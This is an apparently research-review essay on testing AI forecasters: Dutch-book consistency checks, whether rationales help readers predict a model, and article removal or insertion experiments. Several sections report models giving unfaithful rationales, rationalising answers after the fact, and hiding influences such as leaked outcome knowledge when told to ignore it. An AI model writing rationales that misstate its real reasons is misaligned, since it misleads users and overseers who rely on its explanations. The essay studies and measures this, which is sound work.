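A contradiction between forecasts proves an error only if the questions have the intended relation, and confirming that they do is the most delicate step. Suppose one question asks whether a rate cut will take effect by 30 June, and its supposed opposite asks whether the bank will announce no cut by that date. If the bank announces a cut in June that takes effect in July, the answer to both questions is no, so a sensible forecaster's probabilities need not sum to 1. Another call to a language model rejects sets with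 faults like this.

The forecaster then answers each question without seeing the others. If it saw a question and its opposite together, it could make the two probabilities sum to 1 by subtracting the first from 1, which would reveal little about how it forecasts when it sees only one question.

### What a contradiction is worth to a trader

Failures on different checks are hard to compare when each check has its own scale, as with the square root in the Bayes' rule check. Paleka and colleagues express every failure in one unit, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

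One method treats the forecasts as opening prices set by a logarithmic market maker, an automatic dealer that changes its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p′ earns log p′ − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p₀) if it does not. The prices have to move because, if they were fixed, a trader could repeat a winning bet without limit, and even the smallest contradiction would be worth an infinite amount.

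Let a be the forecast for a rate cut and b the forecast for no cut. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they sum to 1. The combined profit on the two bets is

- 2 log p − log[a(1 − b)] if the bank cuts,
- 2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b] if it does not.

Raising p increases the profit from a cut and reduces the profit from no cut. The trader can count only on the smaller of the two, which is largest when they are equal. That happens when

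p/(1 − p) = √[a(1 − b)] / √[(1 − a)b],

and substituting this value of p into either profit gives

V = −2 log(√[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b]).

If the forecasts agree, b equals 1 − a, the expression inside the logarithm is a + (1 − a) = 1, and the profit is zero. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which sum to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. The trader earns this by moving the price of a cut to 0.45, which is between the 0.5 that the forecaster gave directly and the 0.4 implied by its forecast of 0.6 for no cut.

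Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the guaranteed profit is 0.01 or more. The same kind of calculation gives 0.011, just over the threshold, for forecasts of 0.70 on a June cut and 0.60 on a June or July cut. The dealer cancels a bet on a conditional forecast, F(Q|P), if P does not happen, so the bet makes no profit or loss.

The same gap matters more near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its opposite miss a total of 1 by 0.10, as do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, but the guaranteed profit from the first pair is 0.057, more than five times as large. The first pair in effect gives the opposite event both an 11% chance and a 1% chance, and the odds for these differ by a factor of twelve, compared with only 1.5 for 0.5 and 0.6. Someone deciding whether to insure against a rare disaster would care a great deal whether its probability was 11% or 1%.

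The second measure, the frequentist metric, explicitly allows for imprecision. It compares the forecaster with an imaginary one that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurred. The imaginary forecaster's answers also break the rules slightly, by a statistically predictable amount, and a real forecaster fails if its answers are off by more than 2.58 standard deviations of that error. For a question and its opposite, this threshold is close to the first measure's, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.59 passing and 0.5 and 0.6 failing. However, the number 400 is a choice rather than an estimate of how much any actual forecaster varies between runs.

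When Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, it failed 58% of the Negation checks and 41% of the Cond checks built from Metaculus and Manifold questions, by the guaranteed-profit measure. On questions written from news articles, it failed 52% and 66%, respectively. It did best on the And and Consequence checks, failing between 18% and 27% of them. These results are dated, and the failure rates are hard to interpret. A forecaster whose average answers agree perfectly would still fail the Negation check nearly half the time if its individual answers were near 0.5 and varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each failure would prove that one of the numbers was wrong, but the cause would be imprecision rather than conflicting views about the event.

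### Contradictions spread across many questions

Checks on two or three questions at a time can miss a contradiction that only appears across more of them. Suppose five candidates are standing, exactly one will win, and a forecaster gives each of them 0.30. Any two or three of these forecasts are compatible, but all five sum to 1.50 when they should sum to 1.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing a whole set of linked forecasts at once, using a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. A Dutch book is a collection of bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a set of forecasts is safe from every Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution could produce them all. Forecasts that are safe in this way therefore pass every possible test of coherence for that set. A computer can quickly find the best Dutch book using standard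 optimisation, and the search doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) puts the proposal into practice. The trader bets at fixed prices, with a total stake of at most 1. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the forecast that has to change most. For the five candidates at 0.30, that change lowers each forecast to 0.20, so the profit is 0.10. The trader makes this profit by betting a fifth of the stake against each candidate, collecting 0.30 in total and paying out 0.20 on the winner.

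In one study, 15 language models received 60 days of returns on a stock and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping outcomes for the next day, such as a return within a certain range. The average profit from betting against inconsistencies in these probabilities was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were typically within 0.2 percentage points of being coherent, while Mistral's would have had to change by about 20 points. Accuracy differed far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The coherence test therefore separated the models more sharply than the Brier score did, and it can be run before the outcomes are known.

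Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, assuming the stock was still listed. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008. Andrews and Sarkar could compute these profits immediately, but no one can score the ten-year forecasts for accuracy until 2035.

### Noise and lasting disagreement in newer models

An experimenter who wants to learn about a forecaster's reasoning from its contradictions has to separate those that would disappear on a rerun from those that would not. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures to do this for GPT-5.1 with web search, on 1,587 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the linked questions, and a language model checked them. The researchers then reviewed 50 approved sets of each kind by hand and found no mistakes.

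The probabilities forecast for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but they typically missed that total by about 0.22 (a mean squared error of 0.047). For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the typical miss was about 0.47 (a mean squared error of 0.224). When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of every question, the mean squared error fell by 76% for opposites but only 21% for the larger sets.

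If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes nine-tenths of the squared error that comes from noise and none of the rest. A drop of 76% therefore means noise caused about 85% of the squared error on opposites, and a drop of 21% means it caused only about 24% on the larger sets. On those sets, the total would typically miss 1 by about 0.41 even after averaging an unlimited number of runs. Small overestimates probably add up. For example, if a forecaster makes each of five outcomes 0.08 too likely, the total will be 0.40 too high.

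Some of this disagreement may come from the search rather than the model's judgment. GPT-5.1 searched for evidence separately for each question, and a search on whether a candidate will win by five points may find different articles from a search on whether the candidate will win at all. Giving the model the same stored documents for every linked question would show how much of the disagreement remains.

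In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave models the same evidence each time, but in constructed puzzles rather than forecasts of real events. In one puzzle, three news sources with different records of accuracy report on whether a textile factory will close. In separate calls, the model gives the probability of closure, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. These four probabilities should satisfy the ExpEvidence rule, as the correct answers do: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

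The direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to the values implied by their other answers, differing by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Measured in log-odds, the gap was 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, and 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The simplest check is no longer difficult in this setting, because every model's probabilities for the possible explanations typically summed to within about 0.02 of 1. Most failures occurred when a model had to combine several uncertain judgments.

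Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting disagreement. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the same average gap of 0.26. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, and the part that persisted across wordings was 0.11, small enough that it could be zero. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28. Averaging several answers to each question would therefore remove most of GLM's contradictions, but Gemini's would remain. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which used about 16,900, came third.

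Noise explains little of the incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of its questions. Changing the prompt did make a difference. The incoherence nearly vanished when the model saw all 14 outcomes in one prompt, and it rose when they added a note that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, or that the requester's gut feeling was about 70%. So this model can produce a coherent set of forecasts, but it does not reliably base its answers on such a set when asked for each forecast separately.

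Success on some checks does not guarantee success on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on Paleka and colleagues' 2028 checks for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, before and after training on forecasting questions. After training, the average guaranteed profit fell from 0.031 to 0.026, but on opposites it rose from 0.043 to 0.063. For an event given a probability of 0.5, that rise is roughly equivalent to the probability given to its opposite going from 0.70 to 0.74.

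### What a failure implies about the rationale

If the questions really are linked, a failed check proves that at least one forecast is wrong, so at least one rationale, however convincing, accompanies a wrong number. The check doesn't show which one, but Potash's puzzles have known answers, so the conflicting forecasts could be compared with the truth. When Gemini's answers disagreed strongly, its direct answer was usually further from the truth than the value implied by its other answers. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was usually closer.

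Failing the check also does not prove that either rationale is unfaithful. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least one point and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least five, which cannot both be right. The forecaster might have based the 0.40 on disputes within the candidate's party and the 0.50 on the economy and the polls. Each rationale could accurately describe what produced the number in its own run. If an experimenter deleted the polls from the run that gave 0.50, that forecast might well fall, as its rationale implies.

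The contradiction shows that the two forecasts did not come from one settled view of the election. This matters to a reader who hopes to learn something general from a rationale. Someone who reads that the polls are decisive for a five-point win would expect them to matter for a one-point win too, but the forecaster's reasoning for the one-point win was about something else. The reasons may still be good ones. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile contradictory forecasts and found that it improved their accuracy. It lowered the Brier score by 9.3% when it could read the reasoning behind the forecasts and by 2.7% when it could not.

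Some contradictions do count against the rationales. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered no to both of two paired questions when the answers should have differed, and changed their arguments to justify each no. The natural explanation is that the models leaned towards no from the start and found reasons afterwards. The paper also considers whether the models recalled different facts each time, but finds the evidence for rationalisation stronger. A single pair could not distinguish between these explanations. Across many pairs and reruns, a lean towards no should repeatedly produce the same error, whereas chance differences in recall should sometimes produce two answers of yes.

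### What a pass implies about the rationale

Passing a check implies much less, because the check doesn't use the rationale. A language model could copy a set of coherent market prices and write a scholarly-sounding rationale for each. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is fixed, can still be faithful. The copied prices would pass every check whether the model admitted the copying in its rationale or invented an argument about inflation.

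A forecaster can pass consistency checks without knowing anything about the subject. Andrews and Sarkar describe one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but coherent. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 0.5 to every question passes their Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks. It passes seven of their ten checks in all, failing only But, Cond and CondCond. More varied checks are harder to pass with a trick like this, and a forecaster that invents its numbers one at a time will struggle to keep hundreds of answers consistent. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues suggest that such checks might help to detect lies, assuming that consistency is easier for someone telling the truth.

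Even a check that includes the cited fact can miss a false rationale. Suppose a forecaster gives a June cut a probability of 0.55 before the inflation figure is out, and cites that figure in its rationale as the most important thing to watch. Asked separately, it gives 0.55 if inflation falls and 0.55 if inflation rises. It passes the ExpEvidence check, because 0.55 × 0.57 + 0.55 × 0.43 = 0.55. But the two conditional forecasts would have differed if the forecaster had treated inflation as important, so the fact that they are equal is evidence against the rationale.

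## The case for asking whether the rationale helps a reader predict the forecaster

Consistency checks ignore the rationale, so a forecaster can pass them while misdescribing its reasons. One way to test the rationale is to show it to a reader and see whether it helps them predict what the forecaster would say if the facts were different.

People already use rationales to predict how a forecaster would respond to news. Someone who reads that a June rate cut has a probability of 0.70 because inflation has fallen may learn a week later that inflation has risen. They will want to know roughly how far to lower the number, and they often cannot ask the forecaster again. A rationale that makes their guess more accurate serves its purpose, even though it cannot list everything that influenced the forecast. Leaving out dozens of small influences does little harm, because a reader who knew about them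 would make almost the same guess. But if bond prices largely produced the forecast and the rationale omits them, the reader will guess wrong as soon as bond prices turn.

Mayne and colleagues defend this standard partly because older tests are becoming less useful. Those tests plant a misleading hint in a question and check whether the model's explanation discloses the hint's influence, but the hints influence newer models less often, so there is less to disclose. A prediction test does not depend on a model's mistakes, since even a perfect forecaster should change its forecast when inflation rises.

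Anyone who can rerun the forecaster on edited documents doesn't need to guess the result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) concede this about their own version of the test in *Would this change your answer?*, but they defend the test as a proxy for cases where nobody can run the experiment. Readers of a published forecast usually can't run it, because they have the rationale but no access to the forecaster.

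### How two guesses become a score

The experimenter first records a model's answer to a question and its explanation. A second model, the predictor, then sees a slightly different question and guesses how the first model will answer it. The predictor makes one guess after seeing only the original question and answer, and another after also seeing the explanation. Finally, the experimenter puts the new question to the first model and marks both guesses. If the predictor is right a fraction A₀ of the time without explanations and A₁ with them, Mayne and colleagues' score is

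(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀),

which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. The explanations removed 9.55 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, for a score of 35%. A negative score means that the explanations made the predictions worse.

A predictor who knows that a model diagnosed heart disease in one patient can often guess, without reading the model's explanation, that it will give a similar patient the same diagnosis. The explanation should get no credit for such correct guesses, which is why the guess made without it matters.

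The new question has to be one that the explanation could reasonably help with. Changing one concept at a time misses interactions, and it can also produce a case that makes no sense. When Mayne and colleagues tried Matton and colleagues' method on a breast cancer patient in her sixties, it changed her age to her thirties but still described her as having reached menopause at 40 or later. If a reader wrongly predicts the model's answer for such a patient, that is little reason to fault the explanation. A new question can also be too remote from the original. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, and there was no reason to include that in the explanation.

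Mayne and colleagues' own solution, using real records that differ in at most two features, also has a drawback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and gave her job as an executive as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a black, divorced woman with the same job. The explanation misled the predictors because it mentioned neither race nor marital status. But both features differed between the two records, so an experimenter who suspected racial bias would still have to change race alone.

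The result can depend heavily on the kind of question the predictor is asked. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that helps a predictor. The predictor's score for detecting the influence of planted hints rose by 35 points, but its accuracy on ordinary related questions rose by only 2.

### About a third of the errors

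Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all among the leading models at the start of 2026. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, incomes, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five models, four of them from the 18, acted as predictors. Every model's explanations helped on average, raising the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and removing 11% to 37% of their errors.

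In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit a barrier, killing the four men in the car, instead of swerving into four women who were crossing on a red signal. It explained that a car should not actively redirect itself into pedestrians, but when the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading, but their count includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation too. Hase and Potts are stricter, calling reasoning actively harmful only if the predictor is right without it and wrong with it.

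The averages also combine subjects with very different results. Explanations removed 43% of the errors on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations increased the errors by 30%. A good score on medical records is therefore a weak reason to trust a rationale about interest rates.

Some errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 78%, whereas predictions based on its explanations scored 36%. For the largest Gemma model, the figures were 91% and 35%. Most of the errors therefore had some other cause.

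Explanations helped better predictors less. They removed about a third of the errors made by the three weaker predictors but slightly less than a quarter of those made by GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

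### People gained more confidence than accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included human readers. They collected answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on yes-or-no general knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and then altered the questions in seven ways. When language models did the predicting, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. Part of the gain may have come from predictors declining to answer less often when they had explanations. Without explanations, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of altered question, which is worse than chance, probably because it could decline to answer.

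The 28 human participants gained far less. Their accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the same position, someone relying on a forecast will feel they know how the forecaster would react to new inflation figures when they barely know more than before. The language-model predictor agreed with the participants only about 60% of the time, so the large gains for models are little evidence that people would benefit.

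Participants did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the altered question. Other explanations were persuasive but unhelpful. One participant read a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a plausible detail can lead a reader to abandon a correct prediction.

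### Predicting without the reasoning

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* describes a model trained to predict the behavior of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The questions involved checking claims against Wikipedia, solving logic puzzles and doing maths problems. The researchers deleted one piece of each question at a time and measured how much less often OLMo gave its original answer. They then trained a copy of OLMo, which they call a Behavior Forecaster, to predict these effects from the question, reasoning and answer in a single run.

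The Behavior Forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.731 with the measured effects, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which read the same runs without any training on OLMo, scored 0.690 and 0.672. The gap was wider for a small Qwen model, where the Behavior Forecaster scored 0.653 and the other two scored 0.522 and 0.417. OLMo scored 0.226 at best when it read its own runs.

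Even strong readers therefore missed something about which parts of a question mattered. The paper attributes the trained model's advantage to information in the reasoning that ordinary reading misses. However, a version trained on only the questions and answers scored 0.714, while the equivalent version that also had the reasoning scored 0.723. The reasoning therefore added almost nothing to these predictions, and the trained model must have learned mostly how OLMo treats each kind of question. The reasoning helped much more in predicting whether OLMo would repeat its answer on a rerun, where leaving it out reduced the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316.

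Claude and GPT-5.4 always had the reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much the reasoning helped them. But if forecasters resemble OLMo, someone who had watched a forecaster react to hundreds of edited news reports could predict its reaction to a new inflation figure almost as well without reading its rationale.

### Predicting a change in the 0.70

None of these studies used forecasts of world events. Mayne and colleagues came closest by asking whether an employee was likely to leave soon, but the models answered only yes or no, which would hide most of what matters in a forecast. For example, deleting the fall in inflation lowers the invented forecast from 0.70 to 0.55, but both would count as a yes.

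To apply the test to probabilities, the predictor can guess the new probability and the experimenter can measure how far off it is. Suppose that the rationale for the 0.70 names the fall in inflation as the main reason, and that a predictor who sees the edited documents makes these guesses:

| Edit | Actual forecast | Guess without rationale | Guess with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation rises | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
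| Inflation figure missing | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Committee's building renamed | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0729 without the rationale and 0.0054 with it, so the rationale removed 1 − 0.0054/0.0729, or 93%, of the error. This calculation uses Mayne and colleagues' formula, with squared errors in place of wrong answers.

If the forecaster also relied on a news item about bond prices that the rationale never mentions, deleting that item might lower the forecast to 0.55. A predictor without the rationale might guess 0.65, while one who has read in the rationale that inflation is the main reason might guess 0.70. The rationale then makes the prediction worse, raising the squared error from 0.01 to 0.0225.

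Each actual forecast needs to be an average of many runs. With single runs that have a standard deviation of 0.10, noise would add about 0.01 to the expected squared error of every guess. The score for the edit in which inflation rises would then fall from 96% to about 83%, even though the rationale would be just as informative. Mayne and colleagues suggest running both the model and the predictor repeatedly and comparing the spread of their answers. This would also give a model credit when its explanation is that the choice was arbitrary, as GPT-5.2's was in one of the moral dilemmas.

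### Reasons or general leanings

A rationale can help a reader predict a forecaster without giving the reasons for the forecast it accompanies. If the forecaster writes that central banks seldom surprise anyone, a reader might infer that the forecaster is cautious and reacts little to any single news item. That could improve the reader's guesses even if the belief about central banks did not affect the forecast of 0.70.

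Some of the measured gains may have come merely from explanations sounding firm. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' predictors expected the answer to change in 17–39% of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%.

Mayne and colleagues tested how much depended on a model's own reasons by replacing its explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answers. The replacements removed 28–33% of the errors, compared with 30–36% for the model's own. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, but another model's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

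In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a larger difference on questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 3's chains of thought raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 percentage points when it was guessing Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 when it was guessing other models' answers. Much of the gain came from information about the passage. For example, one chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor could then tell that Llama would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, but any other careful model would also decline.

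These results do not prove that the explanations were unfaithful, because two models may have the same reasons, in which case one model's explanation can also be true of the other. Cases where their reasons differ are more informative. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Claude's on her low pay for her age and education. When the experimenters changed her record to show longer service and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors correctly predicted whether each model would change its answer when they read that model's explanation, and were wrong when they read the other's, so in this case the explanations did identify what each model was responding to.

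Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how edits would change behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The two findings are compatible if a model's explanation of an answer reveals something the model cannot use when asked directly about an edit, but neither study tested that.

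An experimenter can control for the forecaster's general leanings by letting the predictor learn them first. The predictor would study several dozen of the forecaster's earlier forecasts and how they changed when the evidence did. It would then make guesses about the June rate cut without a rationale, with the June rationale, and with a rationale the same forecaster wrote about another central bank. If the June rationale helped more than the other one, it must have contained information specific to the June forecast. That extra help may be small, since OLMo's reasoning added so little once a predictor had learned OLMo's habits.

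## Whether the rationale changes when the evidence does

Sarfati and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a rationale changes with the evidence, using the forecasting model Eternis-Forecaster 8B. In one experiment they removed genuine news articles from the model's prompts, and in another they added false ones. When removing articles changed the forecast, the reasoning often stayed the same. When the model accepted a false article, it nearly always mentioned the article. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers scored the two experiments.

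### Removing one article at a time

The removal experiment covered 1,303 articles from 354 questions, and the researchers ran every prompt three times. For each article, they measured how far the average probability moved, up or down, and how much the text of the reasoning changed.

To set a noise floor for the text, Sarfati and colleagues compared the three original traces with one another, and then compared the original traces with those written after the removal. Their score is

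change in reasoning = similarity among the original traces − similarity between the original and new traces.

A positive score means that the removal changed the text more than a rerun would. Similarity is the average of two measures: how many words two texts share and how closely their character sequences match.

The shift in the forecast and the change in the reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would mean that larger shifts always came with larger changes in the reasoning. The forecast moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would on a rerun. Sarfati and colleagues treat these 107 cases as unreported influence.

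### How far to trust the 23%

Shared words are a poor guide to shared meaning. Take three invented sentences:

- Inflation has fallen, so the bank is likely to cut in June.
- Inflation has risen, so the bank is unlikely to cut in June.
- A June cut looks probable because price growth is slowing.

The two sentences that begin with "Inflation" reach opposite conclusions but share 10 of their 14 distinct words, an overlap of 0.71. The sentence about price growth agrees with the one in which inflation has fallen, but they share only 3 of 19 words, an overlap of 0.16. Comparing each removal with reruns allows for ordinary rephrasing, but the score may still show no change when a forecaster reverses its argument and keeps most of its vocabulary.

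A cutoff of zero can also miss cases in which the reasoning ignored the missing article. Even if removing an article had no effect on the reasoning, chance would put the score above zero about half the time. The 107 cases could therefore be roughly half of the true total.

Noise in the forecasts works in the other direction. Some of the 107 shifts may have crossed the 0.05 threshold by chance, and three runs per prompt are too few to rule this out. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecaster built on a model of similar size twice without changing the evidence, taking the median of five samples each time, and the two forecasts differed by 0.06 on average. If those differences are roughly normal, about half of them exceed 0.05. Eternis-Forecaster was probably steadier, because some of that variation may come from the search and summarising steps in Lu and Zhang's system,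 which Sarfati and colleagues' fixed prompts avoid. Sarfati and colleagues set out to check that the shifts from removals were clearly larger than ordinary sampling variation, but they give no figure for that variation.

Reruns also leave out the effect of having one article fewer. When Lu and Zhang added five articles that favoured neither outcome, the average forecast rose by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the forecaster. A better comparison for removing an article would be to replace it with a neutral one of similar length, which keeps the number of articles the same.

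The low correlation is open to the same doubts, because noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. If half the variation in each were noise, a true correlation of about 0.43 would be measured as 0.215. The open-ended questions weaken it further, because a model that switches to a different answer may rewrite its whole argument and still state the same confidence. The correlation is good evidence that the text is an unreliable guide to what changed the forecast, but much weaker evidence that the model's reasoning is as unfaithful as 0.215 makes it look.

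### Silence about an article the model never saw

After an article is removed, the model writes its new rationale without having seen that article, so it cannot explain that the removal lowered its forecast. Any unfaithfulness must therefore be in the rationale it wrote when the article was present. If a news item on bond prices helped produce the forecast of 0.70 for a June rate cut and the original rationale never mentioned bonds, that rationale was already unfaithful, and deleting the item only reveals this.

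The rationale can also stay the same when it is accurate. Suppose two articles report the fall in inflation. The forecaster gives 0.70 with both articles and 0.63 with only one, since a single report is more likely to be mistaken. Both times it writes that inflation has fallen, which leaves the bank room to cut rates. The test would count the deletion as unreported influence, even though the rationale gives the right reason.

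Repetition of this kind is common in real documents. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, mapped the facts in doctors' notes of consultations and found 32% of them in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Several news articles found for the same question probably repeat one another at least as much. Splitting the 107 cases by whether the original reasoning had cited the article would help. Sarfati and colleagues recorded citations by name or title, but their figure of 23% relies on the similarity score alone.

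### Adding a false article

In the insertion experiment, Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article to the prompt for each of 489 questions. A second language model then labeled each resulting trace by whether it cited the article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected the article's claims.

| | Reasoning mentions the false article | Reasoning does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster adopts it | 397 questions (81.2%) | 12 questions (2.5%) |
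| Forecaster does not adopt it | 72 questions (14.7%) | 8 questions (1.6%) |

The model was easy to mislead, but it usually mentioned the false article in its reasoning. It accepted the article's claims on 409 questions and left the article out of its reasoning on only 12 of those (2.9%). A reader who checked the cited articles would have had a good chance of finding the false one.

These counts slightly overstate how often a user would see the article mentioned. They include a question if any of its three traces mentions the article, but someone using the forecaster would normally see only one trace. Of the 1,227 individual traces that adopted the false article, 46 (3.8%) did not mention it.

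### Why the two rates do not compare

Sarfati and colleagues warn against directly comparing the rates at which the model hides the influence of false news (2.5%) and genuine news (23%). The first is a share of all the questions, including those on which the false article failed, while the second is a share of removals, counted only when the forecast had moved by more than 0.05. One question can supply several removals.

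The experiments differ even more in when a trace counts as silent about an influence. In the insertion experiment, a trace only has to name the article once to avoid being counted as silent. In the removal experiment, it has to change by more than reruns usually differ, measured by shared words and characters. A trace that named an inserted article in one sentence and was otherwise unchanged would count as transparent in the insertion experiment, but so small a change would barely register on the removal experiment's measure.

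The articles also differed in strength. The false ones argued for a particular answer, so they were likely to become the main reason for the forecast, which is hard to leave out of the rationale. A genuine article may be one of several with similar information and only raise the forecast from 0.63 to 0.70.

Removing an article from a set of five and adding it to the other four produce the same two prompts, and a model that starts each run afresh can't be affected by which one the experimenter prepared first. The experiments therefore measured reactions to different articles, scored in different ways, and not separate reactions to gaining and losing evidence. For a fair comparison, the researchers could take each genuine article that moved the forecast and ask the same judge whether the traces written with that article mention it. The rate of unreported influence for genuine news might then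 be closer to 3.8% than to 23%, or it might not, since weak influences are easier to omit.

### Why missing evidence leaves less trace

What a model can write about an article still depends on whether the article is in front of it. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models a document and an altered copy and asked what had changed. Three models that they tested on inserted lines had accuracy scores of at least 86%. When the copy had lines missing instead, their scores fell by 56.9% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, through which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation.

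Those models date from early 2025, but Fox and colleagues have since found much the same weakness in models that check other models' writing. They gave eight designs of automated judge the transcript of a consultation and a doctor's note with one error in it. Guessing would score the faulty note below a correct version 50% of the time. The judges did so 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but 50–63% of the time when it was an omission.

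A forecaster in a removal test has a harder task than either group of models because it never sees the fuller version, so it can notice a gap only if it knows what should be there. A careful forecaster asked about a June rate cut might point out that none of its documents gives the latest inflation figure, but it would have no reason to mention that a fourth article about bond prices is missing.

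To test whether a forecaster can register missing evidence, an experimenter could leave a placeholder to show that an article has been withheld. But this changes the question, because the forecaster may then wonder why it was withheld. The difficulty of noticing omissions also affects scoring, since a language model asked whether an argument has disappeared from a rationale may well overlook the loss. Fox and colleagues got better results by listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each, although their best method still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. A scorer could similarly list the reasons in the original rationale and look for each one in the new version.

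### Influence that the forecaster has reason to leave out

Eternis-Forecaster was open about false articles, but models may not be as open about influences they have been told to avoid. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, nine models were told to use only what was known before January 2023. Between 98% and 99% of their reasoning traces did not mention anything later, yet their forecasts were still better on questions whose outcomes could have been in their training data.

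The clearest example comes from questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.136 on them, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. On later questions, whose outcomes neither model could have known, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21). DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from knowing what had happened, though its reasoning almost never showed this knowledge.

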